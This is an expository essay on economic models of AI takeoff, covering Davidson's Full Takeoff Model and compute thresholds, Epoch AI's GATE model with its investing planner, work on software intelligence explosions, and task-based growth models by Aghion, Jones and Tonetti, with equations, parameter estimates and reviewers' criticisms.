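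### From effective compute to output and research

Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, such as a plumber looking at a leak and deciding how to fix it. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. By his definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and firms could make the necessary changes within a year. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI that did 20% of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

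His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, starts each time step by using the effective compute in the largest training run to determine the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that AI will be able to perform 20% of them at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶, again with 2020 algorithms. The upper figure is ten times Cotra's median, because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy.

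Automating a task also requires running enough copies of the AI to replace the people who do it, but this is rarely a constraint in the simulation. Under Davidson's best guesses, a world that could train such an AI could also run about 10 trillion copies of it. He expects AI to be cheaper than people almost as soon as it can do their work, because in 2022 a company could rent enough chips to match a brain's estimated speed for about $10 an hour. Acemoglu, by contrast, assumes that firms can profitably automate only 23% of the tasks exposed to AI.

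Automation then raises output. In a simplified version with no machines or buildings, output is

Y = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where y is the amount of each task that gets done and ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, an elasticity of two thirds. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. People move to the tasks that remain, so each of those gets 1/(1−x) times as many workers. If AI gets just as much done in its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. If AI does its tasks in unlimited quantity, output rises by

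[1/(1−x)]^(1 − 1/ρ) = [1/(1−x)]³

Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating a fifth multiplies it by 1.25 to about 2. The full model also includes physical capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guesses that an unlimited number of AI workers with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold.

He uses the same equation for research, with Y as the amount of research done in a year. If AI takes over half of the tasks in chip design, the amount of research at least doubles.

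The last link runs from research back to chips and algorithms. Davidson uses a form of Jones's semi-endogenous growth equation:

g(A) = r·g(cumulative research)

A is either hardware price-performance or algorithmic efficiency. Each time cumulative research doubles, A doubles r times. The faster ideas get harder to find, the smaller r is. The full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r from past data. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew by 5.4% a year while the price-performance of graphics chips grew by 28%, so r was about 5.2. Davidson uses an r of 1.25 for algorithms. With these values, each doubling of price-performance takes 14% more research than the one before, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 74% more.

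The chip estimate rests on better data than the algorithm estimate. For algorithms, Davidson had to approximate research effort from the number of people writing papers, and the evidence of progress came mostly from particular benchmarks. Between 2012 and 2020, for example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image recognition system, halved every 16 months. For the broader methods that would automate most work, he assumed slower progress, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years. He estimates a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

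Better chips and algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the cycle repeats. Higher GDP also pays for larger training runs. Davidson assumes that investment accelerates once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, when governments and companies "wake up" to its value. After that, the world's spending on chips doubles about every three years. He based this rate partly on how long it takes to build a chip factory and on how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War.

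### The distance from 20% to 100%

Takeoff depends heavily on the ratio between the two thresholds, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is that the higher threshold requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the lower one, but he thinks anything from 10 to 100 million times is plausible.

Davidson had no direct evidence of how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, so he relied on indirect comparisons. One uses OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size would close the gap, for a total increase of about 100,000 times. Another uses human brain size. Studies suggest that a brain 10% larger goes with an IQ about 5 points higher. If that pattern held all the way to a brain ten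 times the size, IQ would rise by about 120 points, enough to span most human jobs. This comparison implies an increase of only 10 to 100 times, depending on how training compute grows with the size of the model.

The IQ comparison probably understates the gap, because AI's strengths are so uneven. Calculators, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which almost nobody can do mentally, but they can do little besides arithmetic. Practical problems with partial automation suggest a smaller gap. If AI can write a presentation only from a plan in some special format, a firm may keep its staff on the job until AI can do all of it. Most partial automation might then come shortly before full automation. Davidson acknowledges that the figure of four is a compromise between weak comparisons.

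### Closing the gap without feedback

Suppose that every year spending on the largest training run triples, algorithms become three times as efficient, and a dollar buys a third more calculation. Effective compute then grows by 3 × 3 × 1.33, or about 12-fold a year. The time needed to close a gap of four factors of ten is

ln(10,000) / ln(12) = 9.21 / 2.48 = 3.7 years

If spending stops growing, effective compute grows only 4-fold a year, and the gap takes 9.21 / 1.39 = 6.6 years to close. The size of the gap matters even more. At 12-fold growth, a 10-fold gap takes eleven months to close and a 100-million-fold gap takes more than seven years.

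Davidson's own growth rates are lower. In a similar calculation, he assumes effective compute grows about 5-fold a year while the largest training run takes up a rising share of the world's AI chips, and about 2.5-fold a year once that share can't rise further. He gets a takeoff of about eight years, while Cotra's growth rates would give 11 to 15 years.

These calculations don't depend on AI's effects on the economy, so an economist could use the resulting capability path as an exogenous input to a standard growth model without losing anything.

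### What feedback adds

Suppose AI takes over tasks at an even rate as effective compute grows through the four factors of ten, and that progress speeds up by 1/(1−x), the smallest boost in the equation for combining tasks. Progress is then 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20% of tasks, 2.5 times as fast at 60% and ten times as fast at 90%. Over the whole gap, takeoff takes 40% as long as it would without feedback, so the 3.7 years become 1.5 and the 6.6 years become 2.7.

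This simple case assumes that AI speeds up spending as much as research and that ideas don't get harder to find. In Davidson's simulation they do get harder to find, but the boost from automation can also exceed the minimum, and the overall effect is about the same:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no automation | 8 |
| Full model, no automation | 12 |
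| Full model with automation, best guesses | 5 |
| Full model with automation, median of 10,000 runs | 3 |

The full model without automation is slower than the simple calculation partly because its chips improve with the total ever spent on chip research. If annual spending starts growing faster, that total responds only gradually.

For each of the 10,000 runs, Davidson drew every constant at random from a range. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which ruled out some of the widest gaps and reduced the median gap to 3.3 factors of ten. The runs also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median date for full automation is 2043, but in more than a tenth of the runs it does not happen before 2100. The website's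 *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff.

In these runs, growth can start slowly and still become explosive. Ten years before full automation, world output doubles every 21 years, much as it does now. Five years before, it doubles every 8.4 years, and two years before, every 2.4 years, or about 33% growth a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, because it is continuous but very steep.

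If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, because the lower threshold is easier to reach and the feedback from AI helping with research starts earlier. With that requirement fixed, an economist who expects AI to be useful long before it can do everything should therefore expect a longer takeoff that ends earlier.

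### What observers can check

Many of the model's inputs are measurable. Companies and researchers track spending on training runs, the price of chips and the efficiency of algorithms. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the online version that Epoch AI built, in which users can replace Davidson's values with their own. Davidson also wrote down assumptions that a less formal forecast could have left vague, such as how much of the world's compute might go into a single training run.

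This makes some errors visible. The largest publicly known training run in July 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 12-fold growth a year from then, effective compute would reach 10³² FLOP in mid-2029 and 10³⁶ in early 2033. If AI still cannot do a fifth of cognitive work when effective compute passes 10³², the threshold is too low. If a forecaster simply assumes that productivity will grow by 2.5% a year and is wrong, later readers have much less information about why.

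The test would be less clear than it sounds, because the share of tasks that AI can do is hard to measure. Acemoglu got a share of 20% and Arnon got 40% from the same ratings. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of Davidson's reviewers asked for more validation than the report offered. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it reproduced the next ten years, and picking out surprising predictions for the late 2020s. Starting the model in 2012 would be a weak test, because Davidson estimated some of the model's constants from those years.

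### The compute requirement

The figure of 10³⁶ FLOP is the model's most important input and one of the hardest to justify. When Davidson repeated the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. A macroeconomic forecast to 2035 would be very different under these two requirements, and observations of brains are not enough to choose between them.

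The reviewer distrusted the comparison with brains altogether and thought artificial networks might match a brain while having only 1% as many connections. In another review, which Davidson encouraged him to publish, Kannegieter gives five arguments for later dates than Davidson's. Davidson handles this uncertainty by using a wide range of requirements instead of a single number, which reflects the uncertainty more honestly but doesn't reduce it.

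A fixed requirement also leaves out the possibility of running a smaller model for longer on each task. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks such methods could cut the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including them brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. His best-guess scenario leaves them out, but the 10,000 runs behind the 2043 median allow for them. The reviewer, who saw a version of the model that excluded these methods, wanted them included because AI companies would obviously use them.

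The reviewer also objected that the model leaves out the way some methods help more in larger training runs, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The reviewer calculated from published scaling laws that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design would grow about 150-fold between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP. A few more inventions like the transformer could bring full automation much closer than measurements on small models suggest.

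### A single ladder of tasks

Davidson ranks all cognitive tasks on a single scale by how much effective compute it takes to automate them, and treats compute spent on text, games or laboratory work the same. Yet AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as OpenAI's first GPT, although the two had similar numbers of parameters. If some jobs require training like AlphaStar's, automating them may take much more compute than one would expect from the size of the model.

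The reviewer thought Davidson had combined his evidence about the gap incorrectly. Going from an average Go player to a champion takes only a modest increase in compute, but that has little bearing on the distance between the easiest paid work and the hardest. The reviewer preferred roboticist Hans Moravec's picture, in which tasks form a landscape and AI is a rising tide. The gap is the height of the highest peak above the lowest valley, so a comparison within one small area gives only a minimum. When several comparisons give minimums, the gap must be at least as large as the largest of them, so averaging them underestimates it.

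This is a strong objection, and it implies a slower takeoff. Davidson's report includes Moravec's landscape and gives extra weight to differences between kinds of work, but his best guess still draws on a weighted average. The reviewer nevertheless expected AI to arrive faster than Davidson did, because a new technique might let it skip much of the progression at once. "Chain of thought" prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering, had just produced a large gain of this kind. Davidson puts the chance of a large jump near human level, one worth more than ten years of earlier progress, at about 6%.

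The ladder also leaves out data. If hospitals or factories have to collect new records before AI can learn a job, more compute may not help for some time. Davidson acknowledges this and expects data collection and other practical work to make takeoff somewhat longer than in his simulations.

### Getting AI into use

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI raises output as soon as it can readily do a task and there are enough chips to run it. Davidson accounts for part of the delay in adoption by defining "readily" to allow a year for firms to reorganise, and he treats practical obstacles as a reason for a narrower gap. The reviewer objected that a narrower gap is a poor substitute for a delay. Growth can accelerate without limit only if each improvement helps to produce the next one almost immediately. If every improvement takes at least six months to put into use, progress can still be fast, but it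 cannot accelerate without limit.

Davidson replies that delays should be short where the feedback is strongest. AI companies can use new models in their own research the day they finish training them, and neither they nor chip factories need to win over customers first. He lengthens his overall estimate of takeoff by about 30% to allow for slow deployment, the time people need to change jobs and the practical work of building AI.

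His reply is convincing for AI research but much less so for the rest of the economy. Davidson says the model's growth rates for world output are probably too high, because a hospital or a school would take far longer than an AI company to change how it works. A macroeconomist could use his capability path, reject his GDP path, and add a separate estimate of how quickly firms adopt AI. But slower adoption would reduce revenue and perhaps investment, so the capability path would need to change as well.

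The model can't make that adjustment properly, because its investment follows fixed rules. In replies to critics, Davidson says he did not model companies as choosing investment to maximise profit. He adds that takeoff could be slower if companies cannot capture enough of the value they create to pay for training runs above about $5 billion. In *GATE*, investors decide how much to invest, and expanding the supply of chips quickly costs extra.

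### Later models

Davidson's later work focuses on feedback through algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, this feedback could outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

The equation for research returns gives the condition for this. Suppose AI does all the research on algorithms with a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.25, the next doubling takes 1.74 times as much research, but with twice as many researchers it takes 13% less time than the last one. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Progress therefore speeds up only if r is above one. Davidson's estimate comes from sparse data and is close enough to one that the true value could be on either side.

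In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start their model at the point where AI has taken over AI research. The model has four main inputs: the initial increase in the speed of progress, r, the efficiency lost when many researchers work in parallel, and how far algorithms can improve before they reach physical or mathematical limits. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, gives a probability of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

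Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain in efficiency could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed to 30 million much more capable ones working at 120 times human speed. They call their own model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers. They based the limits on interviews about how far algorithms might surpass the brain's efficiency. When a reader argued for a wider range, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than in their simulations.

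AI researchers still need chips to run experiments, which may limit this feedback. How much it does depends on how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, just as ρ measures how easily some tasks can make up for others. As *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* explains, Whitfill and Wu found that thinking and compute were good substitutes when they counted all research compute, but got a very different result when they used the size of the largest experiments instead. The evidence does not yet show how strong this part of the feedback is.

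Davidson and Houlden start their analysis after AI research is automated, so they no longer need a figure such as 10³⁶ FLOP. This also means they don't estimate when that automation will happen, or how much other work AI will be able to do by then. Their results could help an economist model late takeoff, but not the years leading up to it.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers more of the path, forecasting both when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between the two, AI also has to learn research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The group forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models behind its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, did. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less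 before coding is fully automated. Feedback from partly automated research therefore affects the date of full automation as well as the length of takeoff.

The AI Futures Project forecasts progress towards automated coding by extending trends in measured performance, such as the length of software tasks AI can complete. Researchers can measure the performance of each new AI model, whereas nobody can tell whether 10³⁶ FLOP is the right requirement until AI gets much closer to it. Compute still matters because it helps determine how fast the trend continues. But coding tests provide little information about plumbing or nursing, so a model of the whole economy still needs a way to estimate when AI will be able to do tasks that nobody has measured.

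## GATE: letting investors decide how much compute is built

In Davidson's model, spending on chips and training grows at a rate he chose in advance. *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) calculates that spending instead. It still depends on an uncertain compute requirement for full automation, but it adds an investor who considers what automation would be worth in the future and decides each year how much of the world's output to invest in AI.

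### A model built like those for climate change

Epoch AI calls GATE an "integrated assessment model", a term from climate economics. Such models are "integrated" because they run a model of the climate and a model of the economy together, and each affects the other's results. In the best-known example, William Nordhaus's DICE, economic activity emits carbon dioxide, the gas warms the planet, and warming damages the economy. A planner decides how much to spend on cutting emissions by weighing the cost now against the damage avoided later.

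GATE models the scaling of AI where DICE models climate physics. As in Davidson's model, higher output pays for more compute, and this feedback speeds up scaling. The feedback in DICE slows warming, because warming lowers output and therefore emissions. Errors are more dangerous in GATE because the accelerating feedback can make them grow from year to year. Economists have long argued over how much damage DICE should assume for each degree of warming. The equivalent assumption in GATE is how many tasks each increase in compute will automate.

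### From spending to effective compute

GATE adds a brake to Jones's equation as chips and algorithms approach their limits. For hardware price-performance, H, the growth rate is

g(H) = θ·R^λ·H^(−φ) × log(Hmax/H) / log(Hmax/H₀)

R is research spending, H₀ is price-performance in 2025, and Hmax is the best price-performance that today's type of chip could ever achieve. By default, chips can become 100,000 times better and algorithms 10,000 times better. The brake halves the rate of progress at the halfway point to the limit, counted in factors of ten. The default λ is 0.14, so ten times as much research spending makes progress only 38% faster, and investors who want more compute sooner have to buy more chips.

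Better algorithms improve every chip already installed, while better designs help only with new purchases. About 30% of the stock wears out or fails each year. Expanding the stock quickly also costs extra, because factories and specialised equipment take time to build. If the investor adds a fraction s to the stock in one year, the default settings multiply the normal price by

((1 + 2s)⁴ − 1) / 8s

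Expanding the stock of chips by 10% costs about a third more than the normal price, expanding it by 50% costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. Epoch AI based the timing on how long chip factories take to start production, usually 1.6 to 2.2 years, but it had to guess how steeply the cost rises. These adjustment costs apply in every run, so the model's very large investment figures already reflect them.

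### From effective compute to digital workers

AI can do 10% of all tasks at the start of the simulation. That share stays the same until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line with each factor of ten:

share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (log C − 30.6) / (36.5 − 30.6)

C is the size of the largest training run in effective FLOP, plus a bonus for inference. At the default settings, each tenfold increase in C automates another 15% of tasks. These tasks include physical work, unlike those in Davidson's ladder.

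The inference bonus can multiply C by about 300, so a training run of roughly 10²⁸ FLOP is enough to start automating new tasks. GATE begins in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it also has about 10²⁸ FLOP a year of compute for running AI. Using that compute for training instead would reach the threshold in little more than a year, which explains much of why growth takes off so early.

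Once AI can do a task, the investor still has to pay to run it. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. The easiest task needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per worker per year and the hardest 10²⁴. With 10²⁸ FLOP a year, the world could run only 10,000 workers on the hardest task, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion. If a task needs ten times more training than the largest model has had, making up the difference with inference takes 100 times as much compute per digital worker.

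### Choosing between consumption and investment

Output depends on ordinary capital, K, and on W, the combined work of people and AI:

Y = A·K^0.35·W^0.65

GATE combines tasks into W with the same kind of equation Davidson uses, with an elasticity of about 0.61. GATE holds A constant, so AI raises output only by adding workers, not by inventing better products or methods.

Each year a planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and research on algorithms. The planner also divides compute between training and inference. The aim is to maximise the total satisfaction of a typical household over time, counting satisfaction in later years for less, at a discount rate of 5% a year. Satisfaction from consumption c is

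u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

With η at 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to a household that consumes twice as much. If AI is going to make everyone far richer, this is a reason to consume more now and invest less. The planner invests heavily only if the expected gain is large enough to outweigh this effect.

AI spending in GATE therefore depends on the price of chips, the difficulty of research and the value of the tasks that AI could take over. If a government taxes chips, the planner buys fewer, AI improves later, and output changes. The planner can also spend before AI has earned anything, as companies do when they build data centres for models they have not yet trained.

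### Explosive growth before full automation

Potlogea and Ho report that, at the default settings, the planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. World output grows by 23% in 2027. Annual growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% once AI has automated 50 to 70% of them. According to *GATE*'s launch announcement, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades even if research on chips and algorithms brought only modest returns.

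Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), a podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand. Reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell argued that even if AI could do all remote work, perhaps a quarter of all work, tomorrow, firms would have to automate almost all of it at once for growth to be that fast. Epoch AI says that GATE's results are not its forecasts and recommends using the model to study general patterns.

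In Epoch AI's experience, GATE's results depend most on the compute required for full automation, the gap between that requirement and the threshold at which AI begins to automate new tasks, and the returns to research on chips and algorithms. GATE's documentation lists a full sensitivity analysis as future work. When Fradkin narrowed the gap, which raises the threshold, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell still got growth of 10% in 2030 with the most pessimistic settings the website would accept.

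The definition of the gap helps explain why pessimistic settings make so little difference. Epoch AI sets the gap as a fraction, by default 55%, of the distance between the largest training run in 2025 and the run needed for full automation. Raising the requirement for full automation from 10^36.5 to 10^41 FLOP therefore raises the threshold for the first gains only from about 10^30.6 to 10^32.6, which is still within reach. A user who thinks that all useful automation is far away has to change both the requirement and the fraction, and the website limits the range of each.

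### How much bottlenecks slow growth

In GATE, tasks that AI can't do held back growth less than Potlogea and Ho expected. The table shows the most that output could rise when AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30%. The calculation uses GATE's production equations and assumes unlimited AI in the automated tasks and no change in ordinary capital.

| Elasticity between tasks | Workers move freely to other tasks | Workers cannot move |
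|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (default) | 51% | 29% |
| 0.45 (low end of the estimates Epoch AI cites) | 35% | 14% |
| 0.17 (lowest setting in GATE) | 22% | 3% |

A rise of 51% adds about 4% a year to growth if it is spread over ten years, and 23% a year if it happens over two. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as the strength of the bottlenecks, and in GATE that speed depends on how much the planner is willing to spend.

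Epoch AI offers three optional changes that make the model's predictions more conservative. One prevents workers from leaving tasks that AI has automated, another reduces the returns the planner sees from research, and the third makes the planner uncertain whether full automation is possible. Potlogea and Ho turned on all three. Growth was then 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

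That run used the default elasticity. In the table, strong bottlenecks and immobile workers have a far larger effect together than either has alone. An elasticity of 0.17 is extreme, and some workers would certainly move, so the 3% in the bottom corner is unlikely. But the middle row is plausible enough that the combined run should have included it.

A single elasticity for every pair of tasks is also hard to defend. Benzell asked how anyone would estimate it for trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He thinks most tasks can replace one another fairly easily, but he recommends a low value because a few essential tasks could hold back everything else. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub objected that the relationship between people and AI will change as AI improves. An AI that starts by doing routine work for experts may later supervise or replace them, so a fixed elasticity could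 get even the general pattern wrong.

GATE's projections may also be too conservative. The model leaves out AI's effect on every technology except chips and algorithms, and it makes research progress depend on spending, with no separate role for AI researchers. Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper after spending about three hours with it, thought this effectively ignored AI that works much faster or better than people. Even the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that in GATE, software can improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the world economy grows by more than 1,000%, which rules out the kind of software explosion that Davidson and Houlden studied.

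### Why the planner outspends real companies

AI that could do every job would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn each year, so spending $25 trillion to get there even a year sooner could pay off. GATE's $25 trillion is about 66 times what the five largest cloud companies invested in 2025, which Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* puts at about $380 billion.

Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh it against the harm AI might do. Investment has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP, and Windfall Trust's brief cites an estimate that the five companies will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027. That is still only about 1% of world output. Investors may well have underrated AI in 2025, but it is hard to believe they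 should have spent a quarter of the world's income on it.

A more likely explanation is that real investors face problems the planner doesn't. The planner counts every benefit to society, while a company counts only what it can charge for. When Potlogea and Ho made research look ten times less rewarding to the planner, investment in 2025 barely changed. But this affected only research, and the planner still counted the full benefit of every chip. A company that owns chips has to compete for customers, who keep much of the gain. The run therefore leaves out an important reason for companies to invest less.

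Adding uncertainty made more difference. When the planner saw a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. Even this planner knows more than any real investor could. Every path it considers has the same threshold and slope, so it is unsure only about where automation will stop. Real investors don't know whether full automation needs 10³³ FLOP or 10⁴¹. They can learn a lot by waiting to see what the next model can do, so more realistic uncertainty would probably reduce early investment further.

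Golub points out that the planner's choices would match those of a competitive market if companies could capture the full benefits of their research and markets covered all the relevant risks. Otherwise, investment could be too low or too high. Companies racing for a monopoly may overspend, and others bear part of any risk their AI creates. Benzell adds that rival laboratories duplicate one another's training runs, and suggests dividing the training compute by five to account for this.

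He also objects to having one planner decide how much the world saves. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, total saving will depend on how much those owners spend. Governments can also change it by borrowing or funding AI themselves. Benzell advised Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate directly. GATE would lose some of what makes it distinctive, since the rate would no longer respond to expected gains from AI, but users could at least start with a realistic rate.

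The planner's confidence may also be misplaced because the automation curve is wrong. Benzell and Fradkin found little justification for its shape, and Fradkin said that nobody has any idea how wide the gap is. GATE lets software replace miners and cleaners without robots and, like Davidson's ladder, leaves out data. If investors expect AI to need new machines as well as new chips, buying $25 trillion of compute in one year makes no sense.

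We can't tell from the available evidence how much of the planner's excess investment comes from missing frictions and how much from a faulty automation curve. Both explanations are more convincing than the idea that investors missed an opportunity of this size. GATE also forecasts capability gains too early, even if the automation curve is right, because its planner buys far more compute in 2025 than companies did. An economist could avoid this by entering actual spending for the first few years and letting investment respond to AI's progress after that.

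### Inferring expectations from investment

Other economists work backwards from what companies spend. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment*, Jessica Wachter describes using investment data to estimate how much more productive AI companies must have become. She assumes that the productivity boom has essentially already happened and that companies are investing to catch up with it. She then uses the higher productivity and the new capital to estimate the effect on GDP.

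Windfall Trust's brief describes a model with similar logic. A boom makes AI companies more productive before they add any capital, so each additional data centre earns more than before, and the companies invest. The inferred size of the boom depends on assumptions about market power, how likely companies thought a boom was, and how much it costs to expand quickly.

These models make AI investment endogenous without deriving capability from compute. They avoid GATE's implausible first year because they start from actual spending, but they can't predict what AI will be able to do if companies double their compute. They also depend on companies' judgement, which Wachter accepts can be wrong. An estimate that takes companies' spending as evidence of higher productivity can't show that the spending was justified.

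The two approaches could be combined by adjusting GATE until its planner spends what companies spent in 2025. Epoch AI already does something similar when it sets the initial share of automated tasks to match current spending on computing. Matching total investment would rule out some of the more extreme settings, but it wouldn't identify a single automation curve. GATE has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and a slow curve with few frictions could fit the same spending as a fast curve with many. Those two versions could still produce very different forecasts for 2035.

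## What standard growth models conclude once compute is allowed to rise

GATE's planner buys enormous amounts of compute because the returns to automation are so high in the model. Many economists who also let compute rise in their models still expect growth to stay fairly close to its present rate for decades, including some who assume that AI will eventually do every job. Much of the disagreement is about how tasks combine and how much the work that machines can't do limits overall growth.

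These economists start from the fact that cheap computing has not sped up growth so far. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that a computer on a desk today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year over that period.

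### Automation when tasks need one another

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began with textile looms and steam engines. In its model, machines take over more tasks each year at a rate set outside the model, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

The result is Baumol's cost disease. When some work becomes much more productive and other work does not, the first gets cheaper and the second takes up a growing share of spending. If factories halve their costs every few years while a nurse still looks after the same number of patients, nursing becomes a larger part of the economy and its slow progress counts for more in overall growth. Automation can therefore continue for a century without growth speeding up. But Aghion and colleagues found that growth could explode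 if AI took over all tasks in both production and research.

Computers seem to fit this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of US business income paid to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. People use far more computing than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown.

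Computing's share of spending fell less than a low elasticity alone would produce. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a fixed set of uses, a hundredfold drop in the price of computing would cut that share by a factor of 25. The actual share fell by less than a third, so people must have kept finding new uses for computers.

### The most that unlimited AI could add

The earlier two-task economy, with its elasticity of one half, also gives the size of a bottleneck when the two groups of tasks differ in importance:

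1/Y = a/y₁ + b/y₂

As before, y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each kind of work, while a and b are constants that reflect how important each kind is. If the price of a task equals what one more unit of it adds to output, the first group's share of spending is

s = (y₁/Y) × ∂Y/∂y₁ = a·Y/y₁

This means that a/y₁ equals s/Y, and b/y₂ equals the rest, (1−s)/Y. If AI does the first group of tasks in unlimited quantity, a/y₁ drops to zero, which leaves

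new output / old output = 1/(1−s)

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. For any other elasticity σ below one, the gain is 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ). Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, and Davidson's best guess is two thirds:

| Share of GDP that AI does without limit | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
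| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 400 times |

The elasticity hardly matters while AI does a small part of the economy's work, but it matters enormously near full automation.

Jones and Tonetti's rough figure of 33% for cognitive work is half of the two thirds of GDP that goes to labour. Their calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining work. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, those tasks would have twice as many workers. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by 48% instead of 19%. Many office workers could not become good electricians, so the true gain would probably be between 19% and 48%.

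### Seventy years of automation, carried forward

Jones and Tonetti also use US data since 1950 to estimate how automation raises growth. In their model, firms use people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper, and both improve over time. A firm automates a task once machines can do it at the same cost as labour, so it saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, as machines continue to improve faster than people. In US private business, the gap between their rates of improvement has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

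The data on automation come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far firms had automated them by each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate that the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth if machines had improved just as fast but firms had never used them for new tasks after 1950. This is a good argument for including capability growth in a macroeconomic model. If compute rises in the model but AI's range of tasks stays the same, the model leaves out the main way machines have raised output.

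The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in the January 2026 version of the paper. Halving the estimated rate reduces the minimum gap between the progress of machines and people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let automation depend on research. A fixed share of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines more than they improve people, and firms automate more tasks as machines get better. Higher output then pays for more research. They run the model once with machines improving at their past rate in private business as a whole, and once with machines everywhere improving at their past rate in the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

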